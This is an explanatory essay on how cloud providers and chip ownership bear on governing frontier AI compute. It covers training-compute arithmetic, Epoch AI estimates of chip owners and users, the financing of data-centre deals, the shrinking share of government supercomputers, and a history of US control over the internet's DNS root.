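# Cloud Providers and the Governance of Frontier AI Compute

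## What is AI compute, and what does a cloud provider do?

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence models; the term also covers the specialised chips that supply it. Most of the chips behind the strongest models are in data centres owned by a few private companies, chiefly Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Some of these companies build their own models. Most also rent out computing power, which makes them cloud providers, and several frontier developers (companies building the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic) rent nearly all the compute they use. A government that wants to know who is training a powerful model, or to stop someone from training one, might therefore go to the company that owns the machines. Whether that would work depends a good deal on what the machines do and what customers get when they rent them.

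### Training a frontier model

A model of this kind is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. Software first splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network processes a stretch of tokens and predicts each next one (the forward pass). The software then measures the error in the predictions, works back through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to it (the backward pass), and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This process repeats with new text, over trillions of tokens. Developers then refine the model with further training, for example on answers that people have graded.

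Almost all of this computation is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers, and AI chips do many of these operations at once. The common reference point is Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) gives its peak speed as about 990 trillion operations a second, or roughly 10^15, at the usual training precision. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, compares data centres that hold different chips by converting their capacity into H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one H100.

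Training a large model takes far more memory and speed than one chip can provide. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its own model family, describes a large run in unusual detail. The biggest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 holds only 80 gigabytes. Meta's engineers therefore divided the model among many chips. They split the tables within each layer across the eight chips of a single server, because chips that share a layer must exchange results constantly, and the NVLink connection inside a server carries 900 gigabytes a second per chip. They spread successive blocks of layers over 16 servers, so one copy of the model occupied 128 chips. For much of the run, 128 copies worked in parallel on different text, using 16,384 chips in all, and pooled their corrections after each step. Links between servers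 ran at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, an order of magnitude slower than NVLink, so the engineers used them only for traffic that could better tolerate delay.

The whole cluster of some 24,000 chips stood in one building. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on what the owners of compute could do for regulators, describes this as a general requirement of large training runs. Methods for spreading a run over distant sites would weaken that point. Faulty chips and faulty chip memory caused nearly half of the interruptions that Meta recorded, and the software had to save the model's state repeatedly so that work could restart from the last good copy. Keeping such a cluster running takes specialist skill, which is part of what a cloud provider's customers pay for.

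AI chips also need a lot of electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers, the network or the cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site on its list, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts for the computing hardware. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

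### Counting operations

People in the field measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations in it. For a language model of the standard design there is a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. For each token, the forward pass takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, which adds four. The rule omits the operations that relate tokens to each other, which are a small share of the total in large models unless the texts are very long. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the rule counts only those. Meta reports a compute budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for its largest Llama 3 model. Dividing this by 6 × 405 billion parameters gives about 15.6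 trillion tokens.

Compute can also be estimated from the hardware. In guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) multiplies the number of chips by the time in use, the peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips actually deliver. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Meta achieved 38 to 43 per cent utilisation on Llama 3. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which presents software for predicting the performance of AI systems, calculates 39 per cent for the same run, but it starts from an assumed efficiency of 42 per cent, so this is not much of an independent check. It also cites a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU chips that reached 46 per cent. A figure of 40 per cent is adequate for rough estimates.

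Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report models to the US government at that level. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number remains a common reference point. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak of 10^15 operations a second performs 4 × 10^14.

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
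- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours
- 69.4 million ÷ 100,000 chips ≈ 694 hours, or 29 days

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two hourly prices per chip for mid-October. Completed rentals from specialist AI clouds averaged $2.74, and the median advertised rate was $3.53. The run would cost about $190 million at the first price and $245 million at the second. List prices at the biggest providers are far higher. Google charges $88.49 an hour for a machine with eight H100s, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). At that rate the run would cost nearly $770 million, though a customer renting 100,000 chips would presumably negotiate a lower price. These estimates exclude staff and the failed experiments that come before the run.

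The one-month figure in this example assumes 100,000 chips, the size of the leading sites in mid-2024. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it projected that the leading site of 2026 would have the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s. If one training run could use all of them at 40 per cent utilisation, it would pass 10^26 operations in about two days.

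### Running the finished model

Inference means running a finished model to answer a user's question, token by token. It has no backward pass, so each token takes about two operations per parameter, instead of the six needed in training. For the largest Llama 3 model, that is roughly 810 billion operations per token. Meta would have to process some 47 trillion tokens for users before inference had used as many operations as training.

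Popular services do process tokens on that scale. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives companies' own estimates of the share of their AI work that was inference: 90 per cent at Amazon's cloud business, 80 to 90 per cent according to Nvidia, and 60 per cent of machine-learning energy use at Google. Those estimates date from around 2021, before ChatGPT, and the split could be quite different now.

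For a regulator, the more important difference is that a big training run is a single job, done on tightly linked chips before the model exists, while inference is made up of many small jobs. A few dozen chips can run one copy of a large model, and anyone who has downloaded or stolen the parameters can run it wherever they like. Sastry and colleagues therefore conclude that rules on the use of models cannot be enough for the gravest risks, and that some rules must apply to training. Training and inference can overlap, though. Developers often have one model write text for training another, which is technically inference, but the Commission counts the compute used towards the training total unless the text is publicly accessible.

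### What a cloud provider sells

Most developers rent compute because a data centre costs a great deal before it earns anything, and large ones are cheaper to run per chip. They can rent at several levels. *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand*, a sales page from the smaller provider Massed Compute, advertises chips rented by the hour and ready in about 90 seconds, physical servers not shared with other customers, and clusters for larger jobs. The biggest providers also offer services in which the customer never deals with a machine.

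| What the customer rents | What the customer controls | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Whole machines ("bare metal"), singly or in clusters | Operating system, software, data, the model | Building, power, cooling, hardware, network, the customer's account |
| Virtual machines (a share of a physical machine that behaves like a separate computer) | The same, inside the virtual machine | The same, plus the software that divides up the physical machine |
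| Managed training platforms | Training code, data, settings | The same, plus the operating system and the scheduling of jobs |
| Managed model services | Questions and other input, some settings | Everything else, including the running of the model |

The first two rows are infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the term that US rules use. The customer can run any program, including one that trains a new frontier model, and the provider does not ordinarily look inside. How much the provider can tell from outside is a separate question. In the last row, the customer can only query an existing model. Heim and colleagues therefore aim their proposals at IaaS and at platforms flexible enough to resemble it, and exclude ready-made model services. A single company can sell both IaaS and ready-made model services. Amazon rents machines to Anthropic and also sells Anthropic's models to its own customers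 as a managed service.

In every row of the table, the provider keeps physical control of the chips. Whoever holds a chip also sets up the network that carries instructions to it, as Sastry and colleagues point out, and can simply cut its power.

### Why compute, and why the provider

Building a model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues (19 authors from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes) focus on compute because the other inputs are so hard to control. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once it is public. The US government, for example, tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Talent is hard to measure, and people's rights limit how far it can be controlled. But compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

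AI data centres can be detected from outside when they are large enough. Epoch AI ranks the world's largest using satellite images, building permits and visible cooling equipment, and it expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. But images of a building don't show whose job is running inside or whether the job is AI. Only the operator or the customer can provide that information.

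Excludability means that the holder of a chip can stop others from using it, and that any hour one user spends on it is unavailable to everyone else.

Compute can be quantified because chips are easy to count and their speeds are published, but the size of a training run also depends on what one chooses to include. The Commission leaves out safety tests and the exploratory research that led up to the run, includes discarded synthetic data if the rest of the batch went into training, and accepts an error of 30 per cent either way.

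The concentration starts early in the supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of the graphics processors going into data centres when Sastry and colleagues wrote. The chips then go to a small group of data centre owners. The next stage is the frontier developers, a few tens of organisations at most, followed by the businesses that build products on the models and finally the users, among whom there is almost no concentration.

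Sastry and colleagues name three purposes for which a government could govern compute. Visibility is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI; a cloud provider might have to report very large jobs, for instance. Allocation is changing who gets compute, as when a state buys time on large machines for university researchers. Enforcement is making developers follow rules, most simply by withholding chips from those who break them. The coauthors disagree about which measures would be desirable. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), a shorter version by three of them for general readers, warns that the same tools could be used to invade privacy or entrench authoritarian regimes. It adds that an operation count does not show how capable a small specialised model is. For example, AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, but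 took fewer than 10^23 operations.

A chip maker could in principle serve these purposes too, and export controls do apply at that stage, but a sale happens only once. A cloud provider deals with the customer for as long as the rental lasts, so it can check the customer again later or stop the service. One provider also serves many developers, and a regulator can compare its records with a developer's own account of its work. For these reasons, Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers should act as intermediaries between the state and developers, much as banks do between the state and people who move money.

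In the comparison with banks, provider and customer are different companies, but at Google and Meta the same firm owns the chips and develops the model. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's use of its own machines, because otherwise a developer could avoid those duties by buying a data centre instead of renting one.

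## Who owns the chips behind frontier AI, and why are they private companies?

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Much of that compute is not used for frontier AI.

### Counting the owners

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so researchers have to estimate who owns them from company accounts. Epoch AI starts with chip makers' sales. Nvidia tells investors that its largest customers accounted for about half of its data centre revenue through most of 2024 and 2025, but it does not give a figure for each one. Epoch AI therefore uses financial analysts' estimates of each customer's purchases and checks them against listed companies' published capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment.

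Analysts estimate that Meta accounted for about 9.5 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024, or 11 per cent of its data centre revenue. Had that share stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking portion of Meta's capital spending, even as Meta spent far more on AI. That seemed wrong, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) raises the share to about 13 per cent. Including AMD chips, it estimates Meta's total at about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the world's stock.

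Google and Amazon also design AI chips, and the estimates count each company as the owner of all the chips it designs. This is largely why five companies hold 71 per cent of the total, though they buy about half of Nvidia's output. Google's share rises the most as a result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. Nearly 4 million of these are its own TPUs (plausible range 3.1 to 4.5 million). All Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent. That figure excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese firms rent abroad, but one estimate puts smuggling in 2024 at a little over 100,000 Nvidia chips, which is small compared with the world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

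The remaining quarter or so is spread across many owners, including SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, and dozens of smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, known as neoclouds. The largest of these, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of data centres in operation when Epoch AI described the group. Some companies and research bodies, such as the US national laboratories, buy chips for their own use. Projects backed by foreign governments made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of those projects too.

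The 71 per cent figure is approximate. It counts chips from when the maker books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. It weights each chip by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and ignores differences in memory and software. It omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design, though Epoch AI notes that these are few compared with Google's and Amazon's. The researchers also count a company as the owner of chips it controls, even where outside investors hold a stake in the data centre. An earlier Epoch AI post put the five companies' share at about two thirds, up from about 60 per cent. The estimate has therefore changed by several points with revision, though both versions show a modest rise.

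The published series stops at the end of 2025, and the signs since then are mixed. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's growth came mainly from customers outside the top five, which would lower the top five's share. Later in 2026 Broadcom, which produces TPUs with Google, doubled its shipments in a single quarter, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A year earlier one could have counted all of those shipments as Google's, but some TPUs now go to data centres that Google does not own.

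### Counting the users

Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so these estimates are rougher still. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers and counts everything they use for research, training and inference. These are its figures for December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Owner of most of the chips |
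|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | xAI itself, now SpaceX |

The OpenAI figure is among the firmer ones. OpenAI has disclosed the total electrical power of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from this power by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. As a check, Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025, $16.3 billion, by rental prices and got 1.64 million chips, close to the first estimate.

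Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a competitor, so it is not an ideal source. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was about 42 per cent of OpenAI's, which might mean it had a smaller fleet, but Anthropic may also have paid less per chip or added much of its capacity late in the year.

The researchers have to guess how Google divides its chips to estimate Google DeepMind's share. They start with about 5 million H100-equivalents and assume that 69 per cent were running by December, which leaves 3.4 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves the cloud business. DeepMind's models might account for 35 per cent of that half, since business customers use them through Google's cloud, and for 57 per cent of the other half. That makes 46 per cent of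 the running chips, or 1.58 million. The 35 and 57 per cent figures are informed guesses, so DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI. The researchers also had to guess how Meta divides its chips. Large models that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram use perhaps half of them, and the researchers call their split "pretty rough".

The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the stock sold by the end of 2025 at 20 million, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. The five developers thus used about 38 per cent of the running stock if it was 16 million, and 51 per cent if it was 12 million. Their share was probably under half, but this depends on how long new chips wait for installation.

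The rest of the chips serve a mix of users that nobody has measured properly. They likely include smaller language-model companies, people who run freely downloadable models, and developers of AI systems for video, biology, robotics and advertising. A rule covering every large rental would also apply to many of these customers, so a regulator would have to distinguish frontier training runs from their workloads.

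Frontier developers' share of the world's computing power is growing, however. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. If two developers with a combined 20 per cent of the stock kept outgrowing it at that rate, their share would reach 40 per cent in about two and a half years. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023.

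### Renting, sharing and competing

OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity mainly through long-term contracts rather than by the hour. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion over ten years to chips and cloud services from Amazon, which is also a large investor in Anthropic. At the New Carlisle site alone, Amazon had installed about 700,000 of its own Trainium chips by the end of 2025, and Anthropic was their main or only user. Both developers use several suppliers. OpenAI began with Microsoft and now also rents from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which it says lets it match each job to the most suitable hardware, and which also means that no single provider supplies everything.

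Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of companies that own chips, so they do not rent most of the chips they use from other companies. Their parent companies allocate chips to them, and they compete for that allocation with the advertising business and, at Google, with paying cloud customers. This internal allocation involves no rental contract that a regulator could examine. However, Meta does not have enough chips for its plans, and in 2025 it signed contracts to rent from CoreWeave ($14.2 billion, up to 2031) and Google ($10 billion over six years), among others.

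SpaceX develops models, owns the chips and rents some of them to its competitors. xAI was the only large independent developer that owned most of its compute. It built Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with some 230,000 Nvidia chips, and began a larger site nearby. SpaceX then bought xAI and, in May 2026, agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1 and part of the second site. The price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either party can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter, reports that Anthropic's own November filing describes two agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. SpaceX has also contracted to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026.

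Like SpaceX, Google supplies computing power to a competitor, renting TPUs to Anthropic while DeepMind competes with it. But Google built its cloud business to serve outside customers, whereas SpaceX gave a rival the use of an entire site that xAI had built for its own models. SpaceX's own developers might get the site back a few months after notice is given.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered owning hardware. OpenAI has a custom chip coming from Broadcom, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* describes a further supply beginning in 2027. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the contracts for the first large batch, which turned out to be more complicated than a purchase.

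A company called AI XPV Platform, which exists only for this deal, borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. It leases them to Anthropic for five years. Separate project companies have borrowed another $15.2 billion to build data centres at five sites. They will rent these to a firm called Fluidstack, which provides the space to Anthropic and helps to operate it. If Anthropic stops paying for the chips, Broadcom covers most of the lenders' losses, up to a limit. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google covers part of the shortfall.

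At these sites, the provider's role is split among several parties. A financing vehicle owns the chips, several developers own the buildings, and Google is a guarantor. Anthropic will have more control than an ordinary cloud customer but will not be the legal owner. A law that places duties on "the owner of the compute" could therefore apply to a company that holds debt and equipment and knows nothing about the jobs run on the chips. It would make more sense to place those duties on whoever physically controls the machines, which here seems to be Fluidstack and Anthropic together.

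### What it costs to own a data centre

At the prices in the Anthropic deal, a gigawatt of AI capacity costs around $45 billion. Nearly $35 billion of that is for the chips and their racks, and about $10 billion is for the building. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Buying that much capacity at the same prices would have cost about $85 billion, five times its cloud bill for the year.

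The hyperscalers can fund such sums from their other businesses. In 2025 Microsoft's capital spending was about $110 billion, Google's about $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion. Amazon spent the most, but much of it went into warehouses. Oracle, the smallest of the five, spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, against $11 billion in 2024. These totals include much besides AI, and they have kept rising. *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), a page from the fund manager GSFM, gives Google's forecast for 2026 as $195 to $205 billion. Epoch AI expected global spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, and noted that capital spending already equalled most of the hyperscalers' operating profits.

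A developer without such profits has to borrow, and lenders charge for the risk. In the TPU deal, investors accepted 5.75 per cent interest on the largest part of the debt, which Broadcom guarantees, but wanted 8.5 per cent on $4.5 billion without the guarantee. The difference overstates what the guarantee is worth, because holders of the guaranteed debt are also repaid first. A young company can evidently raise tens of billions of dollars, and it can borrow far more cheaply when an established company backs it.

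People disagree about how long lenders will keep financing AI compute. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit, since investors had committed nearly $50 billion to a plan that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. By October, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) reported growing fear and exasperation among lenders. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of compute arrangements in Anthropic's filing that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that can be terminated. Epoch AI's argument generalises from a single developer in a very good year, so the later evidence deserves some weight. If credit tightens, companies that can pay for compute from their own profits would probably gain ground.

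### Why the same few companies

High cost explains why small firms do not own large data centres, but not why a developer with money would rent, or why so many of the owners were already big companies before the AI boom.

An owner with many customers can keep its chips busier. If ten developers each needed 100,000 chips for a third of the year, at unrelated times, and each bought its own, they would need a million chips in total, and two thirds would stand idle on an average day. A single owner serving all ten could manage with 600,000 and would run short only about 2 per cent of the time. In practice the saving is smaller, because developers tend to want more chips at the same time. The largest developers also sign contracts of about five years, so they bear the cost of idle chips themselves. The saving is therefore greatest for smaller customers, and within a company such as Google that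 can move chips between cloud customers, its own models and its advertising systems. SpaceX made its deals for a similar reason: other companies valued its AI division's site more highly than the division did, and renting to a competitor at least brought in income.

Most of the present owners already had data centres when developers began to look for AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites a market survey in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 68 per cent of the world's cloud business in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. These companies therefore had sites, engineers, sales staff and customers in place. Meta has no comparable cloud business, but its advertising brings in over $200 billion a year, and the models that select posts and advertisements run on the same sort of chips as language models. Meta could therefore justify very large purchases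 before its language models earned anything. In January 2024 it said it planned to buy about 340,000 of Nvidia's H100-generation chips that year.

Big buyers may also get chips ahead of other customers. By January 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion worth of racks with Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI also assumes in its estimates that hyperscalers pay somewhat less per chip than other customers. Large orders let a supplier plan its production, so Nvidia probably favors the companies that place them, but the order figures don't show that these companies get chips first. xAI, founded only in 2023, had 100,000 Nvidia chips running in Memphis by September 2024, so a newcomer with enough money could evidently get them too.

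Two of the hyperscalers, Google and Amazon, also get compute from chips they design themselves. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* says that TPUs provide about three quarters of Google's compute, while the other hyperscalers depend mostly on Nvidia. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimates that an hour on a recent TPU costs its owner 44 per cent less than an hour on a comparable Nvidia chip. DeepMind also avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin, and Epoch AI estimates that its cost could be under $1 per H100-equivalent per hour, against the $2.74 that specialist clouds were getting for an H100 in October 2026. Designing a chip has a large fixed cost, so it makes sense only for a company that will install very many of them. Amazon has reached that scale, with 1.4 million of its second-generation Trainium chips in place by early 2026.

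The leading machines also need far more electricity than they used to. In January 2019, the highest power demand among them was 13 megawatts, which a local utility could probably supply easily. Colossus needed about 300 in March 2025, and late that year the New Carlisle site had over 600 for its computing hardware alone. A plot of land is of little use without a large grid connection, which requires permits, technical studies and equipment with long delivery times. Companies that secured these early have an advantage that others cannot quickly buy. Oracle started late in AI and narrowed the gap by leasing sites. Between November 2023 and January 2025, it took on more than two gigawatts of data centre leases in the United States, more than any other company. Anthropic's five Fluidstack sites involve several developers because each already had power or was well on the way to getting it, and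 they can all build at once.

The time it takes to build a data centre may be the strongest reason to rent. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and no one can plan and build a data centre that quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A developer that took two years to build the site it needs today would therefore finish with a much smaller share of the world's compute than it had planned.

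Google's contract with SpaceX gives a sense of what ready capacity is worth. Google is to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $11.50 per chip per hour. Epoch AI presumes the chips are Blackwells, which rented for $3.30 to $3.96 an hour under contracts in August 2025. If so, Google, which has more AI compute than any other company, agreed to pay about three times the earlier rate, though prices have risen since and the contract may include services that a plain rental does not.

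These advantages reinforce one another, but other companies can still enter the business, as xAI and CoreWeave both did within a few years. xAI raised very large sums from investors and built unusually fast. CoreWeave relied heavily on a single customer, almost certainly the hyperscaler Microsoft, which provided 72 per cent of its revenue in 2025. The hyperscalers thus use more compute than they own, and part of the apparent competition comes from companies serving their excess demand.

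### When governments had the largest machines

In 2019 the most powerful AI machine in the world belonged to the US government. It was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and scientists used it for physics, climate and biology as well as AI. Pilz and colleagues assembled data on about 500 such machines from 2019 to early 2025, counting only those with at least 1 per cent of the speed of the leader at the time. At four dates the leaders were:

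| Date | Leading machine | Owner | Speed (H100-equivalents) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 3,500 | $200 million |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US government | 14,600 | $600 million |
| June 2024 | A Meta training cluster | Meta | 24,600 | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | $7 billion |

The costs are partly estimates and could be wrong by a factor of three. (The speeds use 16-bit arithmetic, so they are only roughly comparable with the H100-equivalents elsewhere in this section.)

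Over the same period, companies' share of the computing power in the data rose from less than 40 per cent to about 80 per cent. The share held by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15, and jointly owned machines make up the rest. The data cover only a tenth to a fifth of existing AI machines and probably undercount private ones, because companies often do not announce their machines, whereas governments do. The study includes about half of Meta's compute and none of Apple's. The true private share in 2025 was therefore likely higher than 80 per cent.

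Governments kept building, but their best machines improved by a factor of 1.9 a year, while the best company machines improved by a factor of 2.7. The two most expensive government machines in the study, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each. Governments also tend to build a few machines for research, whereas a large technology company builds dozens and uses most of them to serve customers. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which AI products attract investment, investment pays for more machines, and these make better products. National laboratories don't sell products, so a legislature has to approve each increase in their funding.

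El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had about 22 per cent of the speed of Colossus, or some 44,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI was using roughly forty times as much by the end of 2025. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced the government's most ambitious machine, Solstice, which would have 100,000 Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The project depends on a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle, a hyperscaler. Solstice would provide about 250,000 H100-equivalents, close to the size of Colossus 1 and a seventh of what OpenAI had.

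The National AI Research Resource is a plan to give university researchers access to computing and data. The federal task force that designed it proposed $2.6 billion over six years, about what Google spends on capital investment in five days at its 2026 rate. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024, which runs partly on computing time that companies donate.

Universities can also rent chips, but most can't afford more than a few thousand, even for short periods, so researchers make do with smaller models. By one count in Pilz and colleagues, the academic share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65 per cent in 2012 to 10 per cent in 2023. When the US government's own laboratories ran the leading machine, officials could find out what it was doing by asking their staff. Now they have to ask the companies, which usually have no duty to answer.

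## How did governments control the internet's critical resources, and is AI compute comparable?

Until 1 October 2016, every change to the master list of the internet's top-level domains (.com, .org, .de and so on) needed the US government's approval. The government had paid for the early internet and kept this power by contract long after private companies had taken over the networks. Much of the world also depends on AI compute, and American companies hold most of it, so some writers on AI governance treat this history as a precedent. But the two resources are scarce for different reasons, and the US government did less with its power over domain names than its critics feared.

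### Names, numbers and the root

Computers on the internet reach one another by number. Each has an Internet Protocol (IP) address, and the domain name system (DNS) translates names that people can remember into these numbers. Suppose someone types www.example.com into a browser:

1. The computer passes the name to a resolver, a server that the user's internet provider usually runs.
2. The resolver asks a root server where to find the servers for .com.
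3. It asks one of the .com servers where to find the servers for example.com.
4. It asks one of those for the IP address of www.example.com, and the browser can then connect.

Resolvers keep answers for a while, so they can skip most of these steps for popular names. The root servers all hold copies of the root zone, a file that lists every top-level domain and the servers responsible for it. If someone deleted .com from that file, names ending in .com would stop working around the world as the stored answers expired.

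Keeping the root zone is one of three jobs known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions. IANA also gives large blocks of IP addresses to five regional registries, which divide them among internet providers and other networks. Its third job is recording protocol parameters, the code numbers that let programs recognise each other's messages.

All of these records must be unique to be useful. If two networks in different countries used the same IP address, some traffic would go to the wrong one. The Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000), a statement by a committee of internet engineers, describes a similar problem with names. If there were several competing roots, two people who clicked on the same link could arrive at different sites. Some engineers disagreed. *Statements against*, a message on a mailing list for network operators,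 attributes the single root to a restricted implementation and argues that separate roots could synchronise their contents. That may be right, but synchronised roots would in effect be one root, and somebody would still have to decide what goes into it.

A resolver needs the addresses of some root servers before it can look up any names, so whoever runs the resolver chooses which root to trust. The official root therefore has authority only because almost everyone uses it. From 1996 a few rival registries, including AlterNIC and name.space, offered names under their own top-level domains, but only a fraction of internet users could see them.

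### From research contracts to ICANN

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, established ARPANET, the first of the networks that became the internet, in the 1960s. Jon Postel, then a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, began keeping ARPANET's list of names and addresses under the university's contract with DARPA. He later took the work to the University of Southern California, where DARPA continued to fund it, and people came to call the work IANA. *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), a policy statement from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), recounts this history and says that the name IANA referred to a function more than an entity.

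ARPANET had closed by 1990. Its successor was NSFNET, a faster backbone that IBM, MCI and the university consortium Merit began building in 1987 with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF). It connected networks at more than 4,000 research and educational institutions. In 1992 Congress authorised the NSF to allow commercial activity on NSFNET, and commercial networks then grew so fast that a public backbone was no longer needed. The NSF shut NSFNET down in April 1995, and private companies carried the traffic from then on.

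The internet's names and numbers stayed under government contracts. At the end of 1992, the NSF hired Network Solutions to register names in .com and the other general domains. The company also ran the main root server, from which the other twelve copied changes every day. Mueller (2015), a Georgia Tech professor who wrote an early history of the disputes over this system, *Ruling the Root* (2002), traces them to the decision to let Network Solutions charge fees. Registration became a profitable monopoly and companies fought over trademarks, but neither the NSF nor the engineers it supported had any way to settle such questions.

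Postel wanted a new global institution to take over, with the help of the Internet Society and a UN agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). In late January 1998, he had the operators of several root servers copy the root zone from IANA's machine instead of the one at Network Solutions. Tech Monitor reports five servers and dates the change from 23 January to 4 February, while the Internet Hall of Fame reports eight. The root zone's contents stayed the same, because IANA still got its data from Network Solutions.

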